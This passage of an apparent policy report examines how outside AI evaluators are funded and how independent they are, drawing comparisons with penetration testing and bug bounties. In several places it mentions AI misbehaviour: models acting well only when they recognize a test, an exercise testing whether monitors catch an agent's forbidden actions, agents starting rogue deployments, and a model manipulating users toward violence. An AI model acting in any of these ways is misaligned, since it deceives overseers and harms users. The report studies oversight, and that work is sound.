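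Promptfoo's software is open source, so anyone can read, copy and modify its code. Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep it that way and to continue supporting models from other developers. TinyFish, a software vendor, doubted in its newsletter that the promise would last. It argued that Promptfoo was useful because it belonged to no model maker, and that its default judge of whether an attack had succeeded was already an OpenAI model. Users could copy the code and continue without OpenAI, but it would be much harder to bring along the 248 contributors and the corporate users.

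There is some evidence so far that OpenAI has kept Promptfoo open to other developers' models. OpenAI later published a guide for customers on moving their tests from its own evaluation tool to Promptfoo, and the guide leaves the choice of model provider to the user. It doesn't show whether OpenAI would act as quickly on an embarrassing flaw in its own models as on one in a rival's.

The purchase probably did little to reduce outside testing of frontier models, because Promptfoo mainly helped businesses check their own applications. It would matter much more if a developer bought a firm that evaluated unreleased models. The firm's staff would then work for a company they used to examine and could no longer give it an outside opinion. Other developers would also have good reason to stop sending the firm unreleased models, since the results could reach a competitor. One purchase could therefore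 leave several laboratories without that evaluator.

### What enterprise revenue can pay for

Enterprise sales can also make a tester more independent of the AI developers it tests. If a firm earns $10 million a year from four frontier developers in equal parts, and one of them leaves over a critical report, the firm loses a quarter of its income and may have to dismiss staff. If it also earns $40 million from businesses, it loses only 5%, so it can more easily refuse to soften its findings, turn down an unreasonable deadline or walk away from a contract that forbids publication. Donations can give a nonprofit similar freedom, but it usually has fewer donors than a software company has customers.

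This protection is weaker if businesses buy from the tester because the laboratories trust it. In the title of its announcement, Gray Swan calls itself "Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab", and both of its lead investors make the same point at length. If a laboratory publicly dropped Gray Swan, the company could also lose sales to banks and hospitals that have never dealt with that laboratory. Enterprise income would make Gray Swan less dependent on the laboratories' payments, but it would still depend on their approval. Kolter's seat on OpenAI's board is a separate complication. HiddenLayer may be less exposed, because it set out to serve businesses from the start. It says that one very large frontier developer is a customer but does not name it, so that developer's endorsement can hardly be driving sales.

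A second argument for enterprise work is that a firm with a successful filter could use some of the profit to test models for dangers that no customer will pay to examine. This cross-subsidy would require neither a grant nor a developer's fee, and because software can be so profitable, even a small share of the firm's income might match a nonprofit's whole budget. A company with $50 million in revenue that spent 5% of it this way would have $2.5 million a year for testing, enough for a small team of specialists.

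For-profit companies already do something like this when the unpaid work helps the business. Arena would probably be worth running even if the developers paid nothing, because its attack records improve Shade and Cygnal and its results bring publicity. A company can justify the spending to its investors as research or marketing. Tests of weapons knowledge or autonomy are much harder to justify because they produce few attacks that a bank's filter needs to recognize. They might still bring some prestige, as the team's hazardous-knowledge benchmark did for Gray Swan, but after a certain point further tests add little to sales.

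Haize gave some of its work away to help small businesses adopt AI, which was generous and also close to what it wanted to sell. Haize or Gray Swan may have paid for tests of more remote dangers, but neither company's announcements mention any. The public could rely on a cross-subsidy for such tests only if a firm committed a fixed share of its revenue to them and published the results, under terms that a later buyer could not cancel.

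## The precedent of penetration testing and bug bounties

Computer security went through a similar change about 25 years ago, when hackers who had published software flaws for free began to sell their skills. In penetration testing, a client hires people to attack its own systems and report how they got in. In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its products and pays for each one it accepts. AI testing firms have taken much of their method and vocabulary from both.

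### From the L0pht to @stake

The L0pht (pronounced "loft") began in 1992 as a hackers' collective in Boston's South End. Its members took software and hardware apart, publicized the weaknesses they found and wrote the password cracker L0phtCrack. In May 1998 they told a US Senate subcommittee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. In *L0pht in Transition*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier credits them with forcing software companies to deal with flaws the companies had pretended were not real.

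In Decipher's oral history *Nothing's Going to Last Forever* (2025), former members of the L0pht recall that they first wanted the group to cover its rent and electricity, and then to pay them salaries. Consulting jobs brought in too little, so they looked for venture capital. They nearly reached a deal with Cambridge Technology Partners, a consulting firm, and offered to show their worth by attacking its systems. They got into an executive's voicemail and learned how much the firm was prepared to offer them. When they presented their findings, the firm broke off contact.

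On January 6, 2000, @stake (2000) announced its merger with the L0pht. @stake was a new security consultancy with more than $10 million from Battery Ventures, and it called itself the industry's only independent provider of security services. Mudge, the L0pht's leader, praised its "vendor neutrality". He seems to have meant that it had no security product to promote, since he made the same point in Computerworld's *Hackers Are Your Friends*.

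The members hoped to continue their research on a salary. Chris Wysopal, then known as Weld Pond, told Decipher that this may never have been possible, because hardly anyone paid for research at the time. Another member, Kingpin, said that @stake gave the hardware researchers a funded laboratory but could not find a way to profit from their work. Space Rogue said the investors then brought in a chief executive who did not understand hackers and who fired him. They were recalling events from many years earlier, and Space Rogue has a grievance, but their accounts fit the pattern of investors wanting work that clients will buy.

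### Dan Geer and Microsoft

The best-known dispute at @stake involved Microsoft, which had been a client for several years. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), published on September 24, criticized Microsoft's dominance of the software market. It argued that when most computers run Windows, the same virus can attack most of them, so organizations should use a mixture of systems. The lead author of the seven, Dan Geer, was @stake's chief technology officer.

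On Thursday @stake announced that Geer no longer worked there and that his last day had been Tuesday, before the report came out. But on Wednesday morning he had introduced himself to reporters as an @stake employee, while making clear that the opinions were his own. According to EDRi, an association of digital-rights groups, @stake said that he did not have its approval to release the report, which opposed the company's views.

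Both companies denied that Microsoft had any part in the dismissal. Geer told Fisher (2003), in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*, that he had said equally controversial things in speeches throughout his time at @stake. He thought nobody would ever find out whether Microsoft was involved, and said a powerful client might not need to ask. Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* reported that @stake earned a "hefty percentage" of its income from Microsoft.

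A company can reasonably object when a senior officer attacks a client without the company's approval, and no public evidence shows that Microsoft asked for anything. But the case still shows how much influence a large client can have, since staff at a testing firm who saw what happened to Geer would hesitate to criticize one. Geer had also asked nine academics to sign the report, and all of them declined. He said that tenure protected their speech but not their funding.

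@stake sold no product, but it still depended on its clients, and its long client list may not have reduced that dependence much. SecurityInfoWatch's *Symantec to Purchase Digital Security Corporation @stake* (2004) reports that @stake's customers included six of the world's ten largest financial institutions and seven of the ten largest telecommunications carriers. A testing firm with enterprise customers can still be vulnerable if one client provides a large share of its revenue.

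The antivirus maker Symantec announced on September 16, 2004 that it was buying @stake for an undisclosed price. A month earlier, its rival McAfee had paid $86 million for Foundstone, one of @stake's main competitors, according to *Symantec to Buy Security Firm @stake* (Bekker, 2004). The venture-backed consultancy had been independent for less than five years. It had 115 employees, and Wysopal was one of the few L0pht members left. In *Symantec Buys Security Consulting Pioneer @stake* (Fisher, 2004), many former staff said they had left because of the more corporate atmosphere and their mixed feelings about working for software companies such as Microsoft.

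### Compliance and the cheap test

Companies first bought penetration tests to learn how secure they were, but many later bought them because they had to. Card companies require businesses that handle card payments to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which an industry council has run since 2006. Businesses must scan their systems every quarter and commission or carry out a penetration test at least once a year. According to Mohammed Khalil of the testing firm DeepStrike, the current version keeps the annual test.

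The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) distinguishes vulnerability scans from penetration tests. A scan is mostly automatic, takes seconds or minutes for each machine, and lists known weaknesses. In a penetration test, a person tries to use such weaknesses to get past a system's defenses, which may take days or weeks.

The rule gave testers a dependable market, but a company that buys a test only to comply has little reason to pay for a good one. For *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr interviewed 54 people in the British industry: 32 testers, 15 clients and 7 people from official and industry bodies. Testers complained that clients chose mainly on price. One said that clients were "just looking for a tick in the box" and resented any problems the test turned up.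 A client said the reports were often little more than PDFs of the output from Nessus, a scanning program.

Some clients told the interviewers that other organizations deliberately narrowed the scope of tests under CHECK, the British government's scheme, because the scheme penalized them for whatever the testers found. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, a later paper by Knowles, Baron and McGarr on the same interviews, also found that many testers avoided exploiting the weaknesses they discovered. One tester said that most of his clients disliked exploitation.

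The interviews are about a decade old and cover one country, and testers have an interest in blaming their clients. Even a poor test may be better than none, but the requirement did not always produce a test. Fortune (2015) reported on a Verizon study in which regular system testing was the only part of the card standard where compliance had fallen over the previous year.

Accreditation was supposed to help clients recognize good testers. CREST, a nonprofit founded in Britain in 2006, sets exams that the government uses for CHECK. CREST's entry-level qualification assumes about 2,500 hours of experience, and its advanced one about 10,000. CREST also assesses testing firms' procedures. Computer Weekly reported that it had grown to just under 200 member companies.

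Most of the people Knowles and colleagues interviewed thought bodies like CREST had raised standards, but some clients still could not tell accredited firms apart, and CREST did not audit its members' reports. CREST also had trouble keeping its exams secure. In 2020 it learned that someone had posted files online that included exam notes, and it later held NCC Group, a large testing firm, "vicariously responsible" for its employees' involvement, according to PortSwigger's *Security consulting firm insists no student gained an unfair advantage*. NCC Group (2021) replied that the conduct had ended by 2014 and that the investigation found no evidence that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage.

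A competent, accredited tester may still have to work within a scope that the client has made too narrow. The card standard partly addresses this by setting a minimum scope, which covers the whole boundary around the systems that hold card data and any critical systems that could affect their security. A law that required outside evaluation of AI models would need a similar minimum. Otherwise, developers might look for the cheapest acceptable test, and evaluators might earn a steady income by providing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audits of security and misuse risks center on active attacks instead of relying only on checklists.

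Investors now expect software to do much of this work. RunSybil, whose co-founder Ari Herbert-Voss was OpenAI's first security research hire, raised $40 million in March 2026. Its AI agent continuously attacks customers' live applications and documents the weaknesses it exploits. In *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire* (Goldman, 2026), Herbert-Voss said that "we check every box that needs to be checked" for auditors and regulators, but that the real work was changing how customers find and fix problems. Khosla Ventures led the round. The Anthology Fund, which belongs to Anthropic and Menlo Ventures, also took part, giving a frontier developer an indirect stake in a testing firm, though RunSybil tests ordinary software.

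Armadin, which sells similar AI agents, launched in March with $190 million, according to a CyberWire roundup that also lists $18 million for Escape, another automated testing firm. Armadin started with 19 times what Battery Ventures first invested in @stake, not adjusted for inflation. These firms have a ready market because many businesses already have to buy tests.

### Bug bounties and the price of a flaw

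In 1995, Netscape paid people for finding flaws in its web browser, but for years afterward most researchers reported flaws for free or simply published them. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which both started in 2012 and later raised venture capital, turned bounties into a service. They charge client companies for recruiting researchers, running programs and sorting the incoming reports. Large technology companies such as Google also run their own programs.

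A penetration tester usually earns a fee even if the system is secure, but a bounty hunter is paid only for finding flaws, so it makes sense for hunters to look where the reward seems most likely to justify the effort. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied how strongly rewards influence where hunters look. In July 2024, Google roughly tripled its top reward for flaws in its most important systems, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010, and left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged.

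The researchers, most of them at Google, examined 957 distinct flaws that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024. They compared the months before and after the reward increase, using two other Google programs with unchanged rewards as a check. They also calculated an elasticity, the percentage change in flaws found divided by the percentage change in average payment.

Reports of exceptional quality rose 211%, from 1.50 to 4.67 a month, while the average payment for them rose 157%. This gives an elasticity of about 1.34, with a plausible range of 0.36 to 5.39. Flaws that reviewers rated high or critical in severity rose only 55% as payments rose 230%, an elasticity of 0.24. Tier 0 flaws increased by three a month, and the researchers' statistical test indicated a jump at the time of the change. Total flaws rose about 37%, but the same test did not clearly link that rise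 to the rewards.

The researchers also found that reports shifted away from a middle tier, Tier 2. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a few of them were very productive and may have come from other companies' programs. The study covers one company over six months, and the researchers warn that outside events could have affected the results. Still, it gives fairly good evidence that rewards influence where skilled people look as well as how hard they work, so a company's choice of what to pay for also affects which flaws outsiders are likely to find.

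The company also decides which reports deserve payment. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) analyzed 9,942 reports from 316 programs and found preliminary evidence that reviewers sometimes reached different decisions on nearly identical reports and slightly favored researchers with better reputations. Many poor AI-written reports in 2025 made reviewing harder.

Confidentiality terms create a further problem. Many programs, especially those open only by invitation, forbid researchers to publish a flaw without the company's permission. This is reasonable, since criminals could use a flaw that the company has not yet fixed. But if the agreement sets no deadline, the company can leave the flaw in place for years without the public knowing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes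 the details. A bounty hunter who accepts confidentiality gives up that kind of pressure, which the L0pht had used effectively. Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can learn about bounties, since all 9,942 reports in the study were ones that companies had allowed to become public. Outside evaluators of AI models often accept similar limits on publication.

AI developers have started their own bounties. OpenAI's first, launched on Bugcrowd in 2023, paid for ordinary security flaws but excluded jailbreaks, because OpenAI did not regard them as separate bugs it could fix one at a time. Anthropic has since offered rewards for universal jailbreaks through HackerOne, and Gray Swan's Arena applies the same idea as a competition.

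*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that combines both approaches. The developer pays contractors a flat wage plus a bonus based on how much risk they demonstrate, and pays bounty participants only when they get the model to fulfill a harmful request. The wage gives contractors a reason to keep working on a safeguard that seems too strong to be worth a bounty hunter's time, and the bounty brings in people with other ideas.

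### How far the comparison holds for AI

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red-teaming as a specialized form of cybersecurity red-teaming. The comparison fits the commercial relationship well. Much like a bank that hires a penetration tester, a developer that hires an evaluator pays, or at least grants access, and decides which systems the evaluator may examine and for how long. The pressures that Knowles and colleagues described in Britain could therefore easily appear in AI testing. They may even be stronger, since there are only a few frontier developers, and an AI evaluator would find it harder than a penetration tester to replace a lost client.

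The client also normally owns the report. AI developers have been more open than most businesses, summarizing some outside findings in system cards, while a bank rarely publishes anything about its penetration tests. However, the developer usually still has a say over what appears.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to who is harmed by a bad test. A shop that loses its customers' card numbers may face fines, lawsuits and lost business, so it has some reason to want a real test. But banks and cardholders bear part of the cost, which helps explain why the card industry did not leave testing to each shop's judgment. If someone used an AI model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims would have no connection to the developer. Card companies can refuse to process payments for a shop that skips its test, but no private body has comparable power over a frontier developer. Governments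 could acquire such power, but so far the main arrangements in the United States are voluntary.

Penetration testing also differs technically, because a tester can check a fix by repeating the attack. Suppose a tester gets into a shop's database by typing a command into its search box. The shop's programmers can correct the code, and the tester can try the command again. If it fails, that flaw is fixed. In practice, clients often fix one instance and ignore the underlying cause, and a retest usually costs extra, but everyone agrees on what the retest should show.

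A jailbreak is harder to retest because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. *AVISE* (2026) notes that most security testing frameworks for language models evaluate each attempt in isolation, although random variation makes it necessary to consider many together. If a jailbreak still works 1% of the time after a repair, a single retest has a 99% chance of missing it, and a tester would need about 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. An attacker who can try 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed. Even hundreds of failed attempts with one prompt would show little about a reworded version.

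Some findings cannot be patched like a software bug. If an evaluator discovers that a model can break into well-defended networks, the developer can restrict access, train the model to refuse or decide not to release it, and each of those protections then needs its own test. Bounties are of limited use for finding such abilities because the most informative tests use unreleased models without safeguards, which a developer could hardly give to the public.

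Researchers also disagree on what an AI red team should do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or criteria, and that some of the work may be more for show than for reducing risk. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) adds that the field lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. British penetration testers had no common method either, and mostly assembled their own from public guides. They could manage without one because they could convince a client by showing him his own customer database on their screen.

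For loss of control, there is no agreed test result that would be equally convincing. A model may behave well only because it has recognized the test, and if it misbehaves, the developer can argue that the situation was artificial. The closest equivalent to a penetration test is probably an attack on the systems that monitor an AI agent, such as METR's exercise at Anthropic, because the testers can see whether a forbidden action goes unnoticed. The developer can then fix the monitoring and invite them to try again. But even if the monitoring caught every attempt, the test wouldn't show whether the agent would try such an action on its own.

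## Living on philanthropy and refusing developers' money

METR tests frontier models without taking money from their developers, unlike penetration testers and bug bounty hunters, who are paid by the companies whose systems they attack. Donations provide most of its funding, but it still needs developers' permission to examine their unreleased models.

### METR's rules on money

METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it charges nothing for its risk assessments. It also refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, including gifts that others make "at the direction of" those employees. Wealthy people often give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that pays out grants on the donor's advice. Without the "at the direction of" wording, an Anthropic engineer could donate to METR through such a fund, and the gift would arrive under the fund's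 name.

METR's rule used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post, METR said it was open to gifts from individual lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Based on METR's 2024 contributions, that limit would have allowed almost $6.8 million a year from people whose shares gain value when their employer does well. The stricter rule probably reduces METR's donations, since many people who worry about advanced AI and can afford large gifts work for the developers.

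A former employee may still own shares, which raises a similar problem. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. She has written that she sold all her OpenAI equity to minimize any conflict of interest, real or perceived. METR promises that its reports on companies will disclose any conflicts it cannot remove.

METR does accept free access to models and free tokens. It also takes government money from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and from the European AI Office contract, which provides a small part of its income. These governments don't sell frontier models, so they have less reason than a developer to want a reassuring result, although a government that hopes to attract AI companies might not welcome an alarming one.

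AVERI, another nonprofit auditor, also refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). When someone asked its head, Miles Brundage, whether Google DeepMind had paid for an audit, he said AVERI had taken no compensation for the work. METR's ban is wider because it covers every employee of those companies.

### METR's income from 2024 to 2026

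METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. Its first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED that brings donors together to fund large projects. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration with RAND to develop and deploy tests for dangerous capabilities, with about $17 million of this for METR.

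METR's 2024 tax filing, as reported in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows contributions of $13,603,035, or 99.7% of revenue, with the rest coming from investment income. METR reported no income from program services, the category in which an evaluation fee would normally appear. This supports METR's claim that no developer paid it for testing that year, but it doesn't rule out a gift from a company, because all gifts are reported as contributions. The contract with the European AI Office probably began later, since payments under it would also normally count as program income.

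METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on pay. It ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that rate. In its *Progress Report* (2025), covering September to November, METR sought funding for three lines of work in 2026: measuring what AI agents can do, assessing the risk of loss of control across the industry, and testing automated systems that monitor AI agents. Each could use about $5 million, so together they would cost almost twice what METR spent in 2024.

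METR announced in August 2026 that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports this as money raised, but commitments are promises, which donors may pay over several years.

| Period | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | About $17 million | METR's share of the Audacious Project funding |
| 2024 | $13.6 million | Contributions METR reported for the year |
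| 2024 | $8.2 million | METR's spending |
| Late 2025 | About $15 million | Funding METR sought for 2026 |
| August 2026 | About $71 million | Commitments from the previous six months |

These figures should not be added together, because the 2024 contributions may include part of the Audacious money and some later commitments may cover work METR was already planning.

METR's $71 million is close to the $80 million that Irregular raised from investors in its first two rounds, and METR gave up no shares for it. This weakens the argument that only venture capital can supply large sums quickly. But METR had already published well-known research and worked with most of the large developers, so a new nonprofit could hardly expect to raise as much.

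### The argument for refusing fees

A developer that pays an evaluator can reward it with more work, cut its fee or drop it. An evaluator that knows this may soften its findings, perhaps without noticing. If the evaluator takes no fee, the developer loses this influence. METR says its independent funding helps keep its research accurate.

Developers have power over the evaluators they pay, because even a contract that forbids tying the fee to the result can't oblige the developer to hire the same evaluator again.

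It is less certain that evaluators give in. They have a commercial reason to be honest, because a developer that pays for an outside opinion partly wants credibility, which an evaluator known for flattering its clients can't provide. But outsiders usually can't repeat a test on an unreleased model, so an evaluator could omit an awkward result without anyone noticing for years. The most useful evidence would come from comparing paid and unpaid evaluators' reports on the same model, but this is difficult because they usually test for different things. Dan Geer's dismissal from @stake shows that staff at a paid testing firm can have reason to fear offending a client, even without proof that the client asked for anything.

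A small fee also gives a developer much less influence than a large one. A complete ban is therefore stricter than it needs to be, but it is much easier to explain and check than a limit of, say, 10%. Under METR's old limit on employees' gifts, for example, an evaluator could have taken 45% of its income from laboratory staff, but few critics would have called that evaluator independent.

### Free tokens as a payment in kind

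If an evaluator needs $1 million worth of tokens a year and developers supply them for free, it has $1 million more to spend on salaries, just as if they had given it the cash. By this reasoning, METR does accept payment from AI companies, but in tokens rather than money.

Whether this is fair depends on how METR uses the tokens, which it says are for "evaluations, research, and engineering". When OpenAI supplies tokens for testing an OpenAI model, it is giving the tester what the test requires. But if METR's programmers use donated tokens to write METR's own software, the developer is covering an ordinary business expense, and that payment in kind is hard to distinguish from a donation.

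METR partly conceded the point in the fundraising post. It gave free access as an example of its own conflicting incentives and said that several laboratories provided this access even when METR wasn't running a specific evaluation.

Developers probably gain only modest influence over METR now by giving it free tokens. With $71 million in commitments, METR could afford to buy tokens for publicly available models, so losing the free supply would mostly cost it money. It could also buy the tokens for its everyday engineering and accept free ones only for evaluations. METR describes the quantity of free tokens as significant but gives no dollar value. Publishing that value each year would let readers judge the influence for themselves.

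### Access as a source of pressure

An evaluator can't buy access to an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. In an earlier statement about its role, METR described its pre-release work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as informal. It said it wanted formal arrangements with commitments to give evaluators access, but didn't yet have them.

In early 2026, METR carried out a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies had influenced the design of the process and some of its judgment calls. It set a relatively high bar for objecting when a company wanted to remove information. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities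 or safety.

METR stands by the report's conclusions, and careful researchers often leave out weak claims. But METR could have told readers more than the report does about which of the four companies had the poorest safeguards. None of the four had paid for the work, yet METR felt some of the pressure that people usually blame on fees.

A developer still has more power over an evaluator it pays than over one that relies on it only for access. Suppose two evaluators each spend $10 million a year, and one of them earns $4 million of that from a single developer. If both publish reports that the developer dislikes and it cuts them off, the paid evaluator loses its access and 40% of its income, and may have to dismiss many of its staff. The unpaid one loses its access but can still pay its staff to work on other models. METR, for example, has tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's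 gpt-oss-120b, both of which anyone can download. It has also studied how much AI tools help programmers, which requires no access to unreleased models.

So refusing fees protects METR's survival better than it protects the wording of any one report. But donors support METR partly because of its inside access to developers, and if several developers withdrew that access at once, some donors might eventually stop giving.

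SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority over the company that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Anthropic had already named METR as an example of the outside evaluators it was willing to embed among its staff, a plan that raises further questions about independence. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some AI lab staff. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

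Refusing developers' money does not remove personal and professional ties to them. Several of METR's staff have worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which is partly why they know how to test the models. Barnes also signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause when she left OpenAI, though she later received legal advice that the clause was unlikely to be enforceable. An evaluator could avoid these connections by hiring only people who had never worked at a frontier developer or made friends there, but it would then struggle to find anyone who understood the systems well.

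### The argument for charging developers

Apollo Research takes the opposite view of fees. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which Apollo published about two months before becoming a company, argues that evaluators should receive fair market value for their work, as people in larger, established industries do. Apollo generally asks for payment until the field is developed enough for other arrangements to be promising.

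Apollo won't accept pay that depends on the outcome, or work that would misrepresent its findings. It keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Outside its evaluation contracts, it also declines grants and investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

Apollo accepts fees from developers but not gifts, while METR accepts free tokens but not fees. Apollo's distinction makes sense, because a fee pays for a defined piece of work, and neither side owes the other anything once the evaluator has delivered it. A gift has no agreed price, so the recipient may feel that it owes the giver goodwill. But an evaluator that receives a fee also hopes for another, and Apollo's rules don't address this.

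The best argument for charging developers is probably that an evaluator's income would then grow with its workload. If a thorough evaluation cost $300,000, twenty would cost $6 million, almost three-quarters of what METR spent in 2024. An evaluator that doesn't charge has to persuade donors to give more as developers release more models, and those donations in effect subsidize very rich companies that could easily pay for the evaluations themselves.

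Free evaluations might also make it harder for other evaluators to charge. A developer that can cite a free METR assessment in its system card has less reason to pay Apollo for a similar one. METR is probably too small for this to have much effect, and its work only partly overlaps with Apollo's, but it could become a problem if several well-funded nonprofits offered the same service.

Companies pay the accountants who audit them, but the law requires the audits, sets standards for them and lets regulators punish auditors who do them badly. A frontier developer in the United States can usually decline an outside evaluation, so an AI evaluator that offends its client has far less protection than an accountant. Until evaluators have similar protection, METR's refusal of fees is the safer choice for tests that could embarrass a developer. Apollo's approach is easier to defend for routine work,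 such as checking whether a developer has run its own tests correctly.

### How independent donors are

Donors can also influence an evaluator, since a foundation can decline to renew a grant just as a developer can threaten to cancel a contract. METR explains in *Why donate?* that it addresses this by relying on a wide range of independent donors. It names more than a dozen, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Sijbrandij Foundation, and individuals such as Dylan Field, who runs the design-software company Figma.

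A long list of donors doesn't show how much each one gives. If METR spread the $17 million from the Audacious Project over three years, each year's share would equal more than two-thirds of its 2024 spending, although several donors may have contributed to that one grant. Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its confidentiality policy covers funding, with levels ranging from public to restricted within the organization.

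Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each support both METR and FAR.AI, so if either donor changed its priorities, both evaluators could lose money in the same year. Something similar happened on a larger scale in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and its philanthropic fund, which had promised large sums to AI safety work, collapsed with it.

Some of these donors have also invested in AI companies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes the wealth of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round. The trading firm Jane Street has also invested in Anthropic, although METR thanks individuals from the firm, not the firm itself. So METR would have to refuse $1,000 from a junior engineer at Anthropic,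 but it accepts grants funded by investors who may have owned far more of the company than that engineer.

METR has a reasonable case for accepting money from investors in AI developers while refusing it from the developers' employees. An outside investor usually can't decide whether METR gets access to a model, and one who wanted to shield Anthropic from criticism would have little reason to fund METR. Refusing employees' gifts is also simpler than refusing gifts from anyone with a stake in AI, which would exclude most large investors and many people with ordinary retirement savings. Still, a donor with a large stake in one developer has a more serious conflict than most of the employees whose money METR turns down, and METR could reasonably ask its largest donors to disclose such holdings.

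Critics have also objected to the donors' views. Infobae reports that several of METR's main funders have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into the risks of AI. Its account of the criticism of METR names David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration.

METR has sometimes published results that would disappoint donors who wanted alarming ones. Its randomized trial found that experienced open-source programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. Its 2026 pilot report was worrying but measured. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make those deployments very hard to stop.

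Donors probably have more influence over which questions METR asks. Its three lines of work for 2026 all concern loss of control, the main concern of many donors who fear an AI catastrophe. But Barnes and her colleagues cared about loss of control before most of these donors found them. As with Irregular's founders and their investors, it's hard to separate the money's influence from people's tendency to look for funders who already agree with them.

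### FAR.AI and the developers' fund

FAR.AI is harder to classify because one of the five principal supporters it named for 2025 was the AI Safety Fund, which began in 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists.

A shared fund gives each developer less influence than a direct grant would. If FAR.AI criticized Google, Google couldn't cancel FAR.AI's payment on its own, because other companies and donors also contribute and the fund chooses its grantees. The developers could still cut their contributions together, and they share some interests, so a fund that depends on them might hesitate to support research showing that all of their models had the same embarrassing weakness. METR's ban on company money would be hard to reconcile with such a grant, since part of the money would still come from AI companies.

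FAR.AI argues in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that having several funders helps it stay independent while it works with frontier laboratories and government agencies, and makes it less vulnerable when a source of funding dries up. The announcement doesn't list how much each funder gave. If the AI Safety Fund provided $1 million of the $30 million, FAR.AI could lose that support without much trouble, but a loss of $10 million would be harder to absorb. Besides paying for testing, FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start an AI governance team, and expand its fellowships and workshops.

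FAR.AI's published work gives some support to its claim of independence. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, credits FAR.AI with finding that Google's Gemini would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though the model refused the same request when asked directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and reduced Gemini's compliance with such requests by more than 50 percentage points.

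Google had put money into the AI Safety Fund, so this was a criticism of one of the fund's backers. It suggests that indirect industry money doesn't prevent an evaluator from publishing something a developer would dislike, at least about a model that is already public. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Founders Pledge was recommending a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI and had reason to present FAR.AI's record favorably, and a single finding can't show what FAR.AI might have chosen not to study. A report on an unreleased model would be a better test, since Google could then withhold access as well as money.

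The Founders Pledge grant also shows why timing can be a weakness of philanthropy. It pays for manipulation tests that FAR.AI is developing for a group of organizations working with the European AI Office, which needed them before an enforcement deadline in August. Founders Pledge warned that the nonprofits doing this work needed money soon. A nonprofit with no reserves has to wait until a donor agrees to fund it. This is less of a problem for METR than for smaller groups because of METR's success in 2026.

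### Competing with the developers for staff

Even a rich nonprofit has to compete with AI developers for staff. METR's highest-paid employee earned about $268,000 in 2024, including pay from a related organization. According to *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026), an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median pay of American professors of philosophy, political science and economics, which ranges from $80,000 to $124,000. Before counting any shares, the economist earns roughly as much as METR's best-paid staff did two years earlier.

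METR has tried to close the pay gap. It argued in its fundraising post that it had to compete directly with the laboratories for staff, because it needs people who understand the newest safety research well enough to challenge a developer's claims. METR now promises on its *Careers* page base salaries competitive with those at the top laboratories. The promise covers only base pay, however, and shares in a fast-growing developer can be worth more than the salary.

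Hashim suggests that access may tempt outside experts to join a developer even more than pay does, since people inside can see systems and decisions that outsiders can't. METR can offer some of that access, but only as much as the developers allow.

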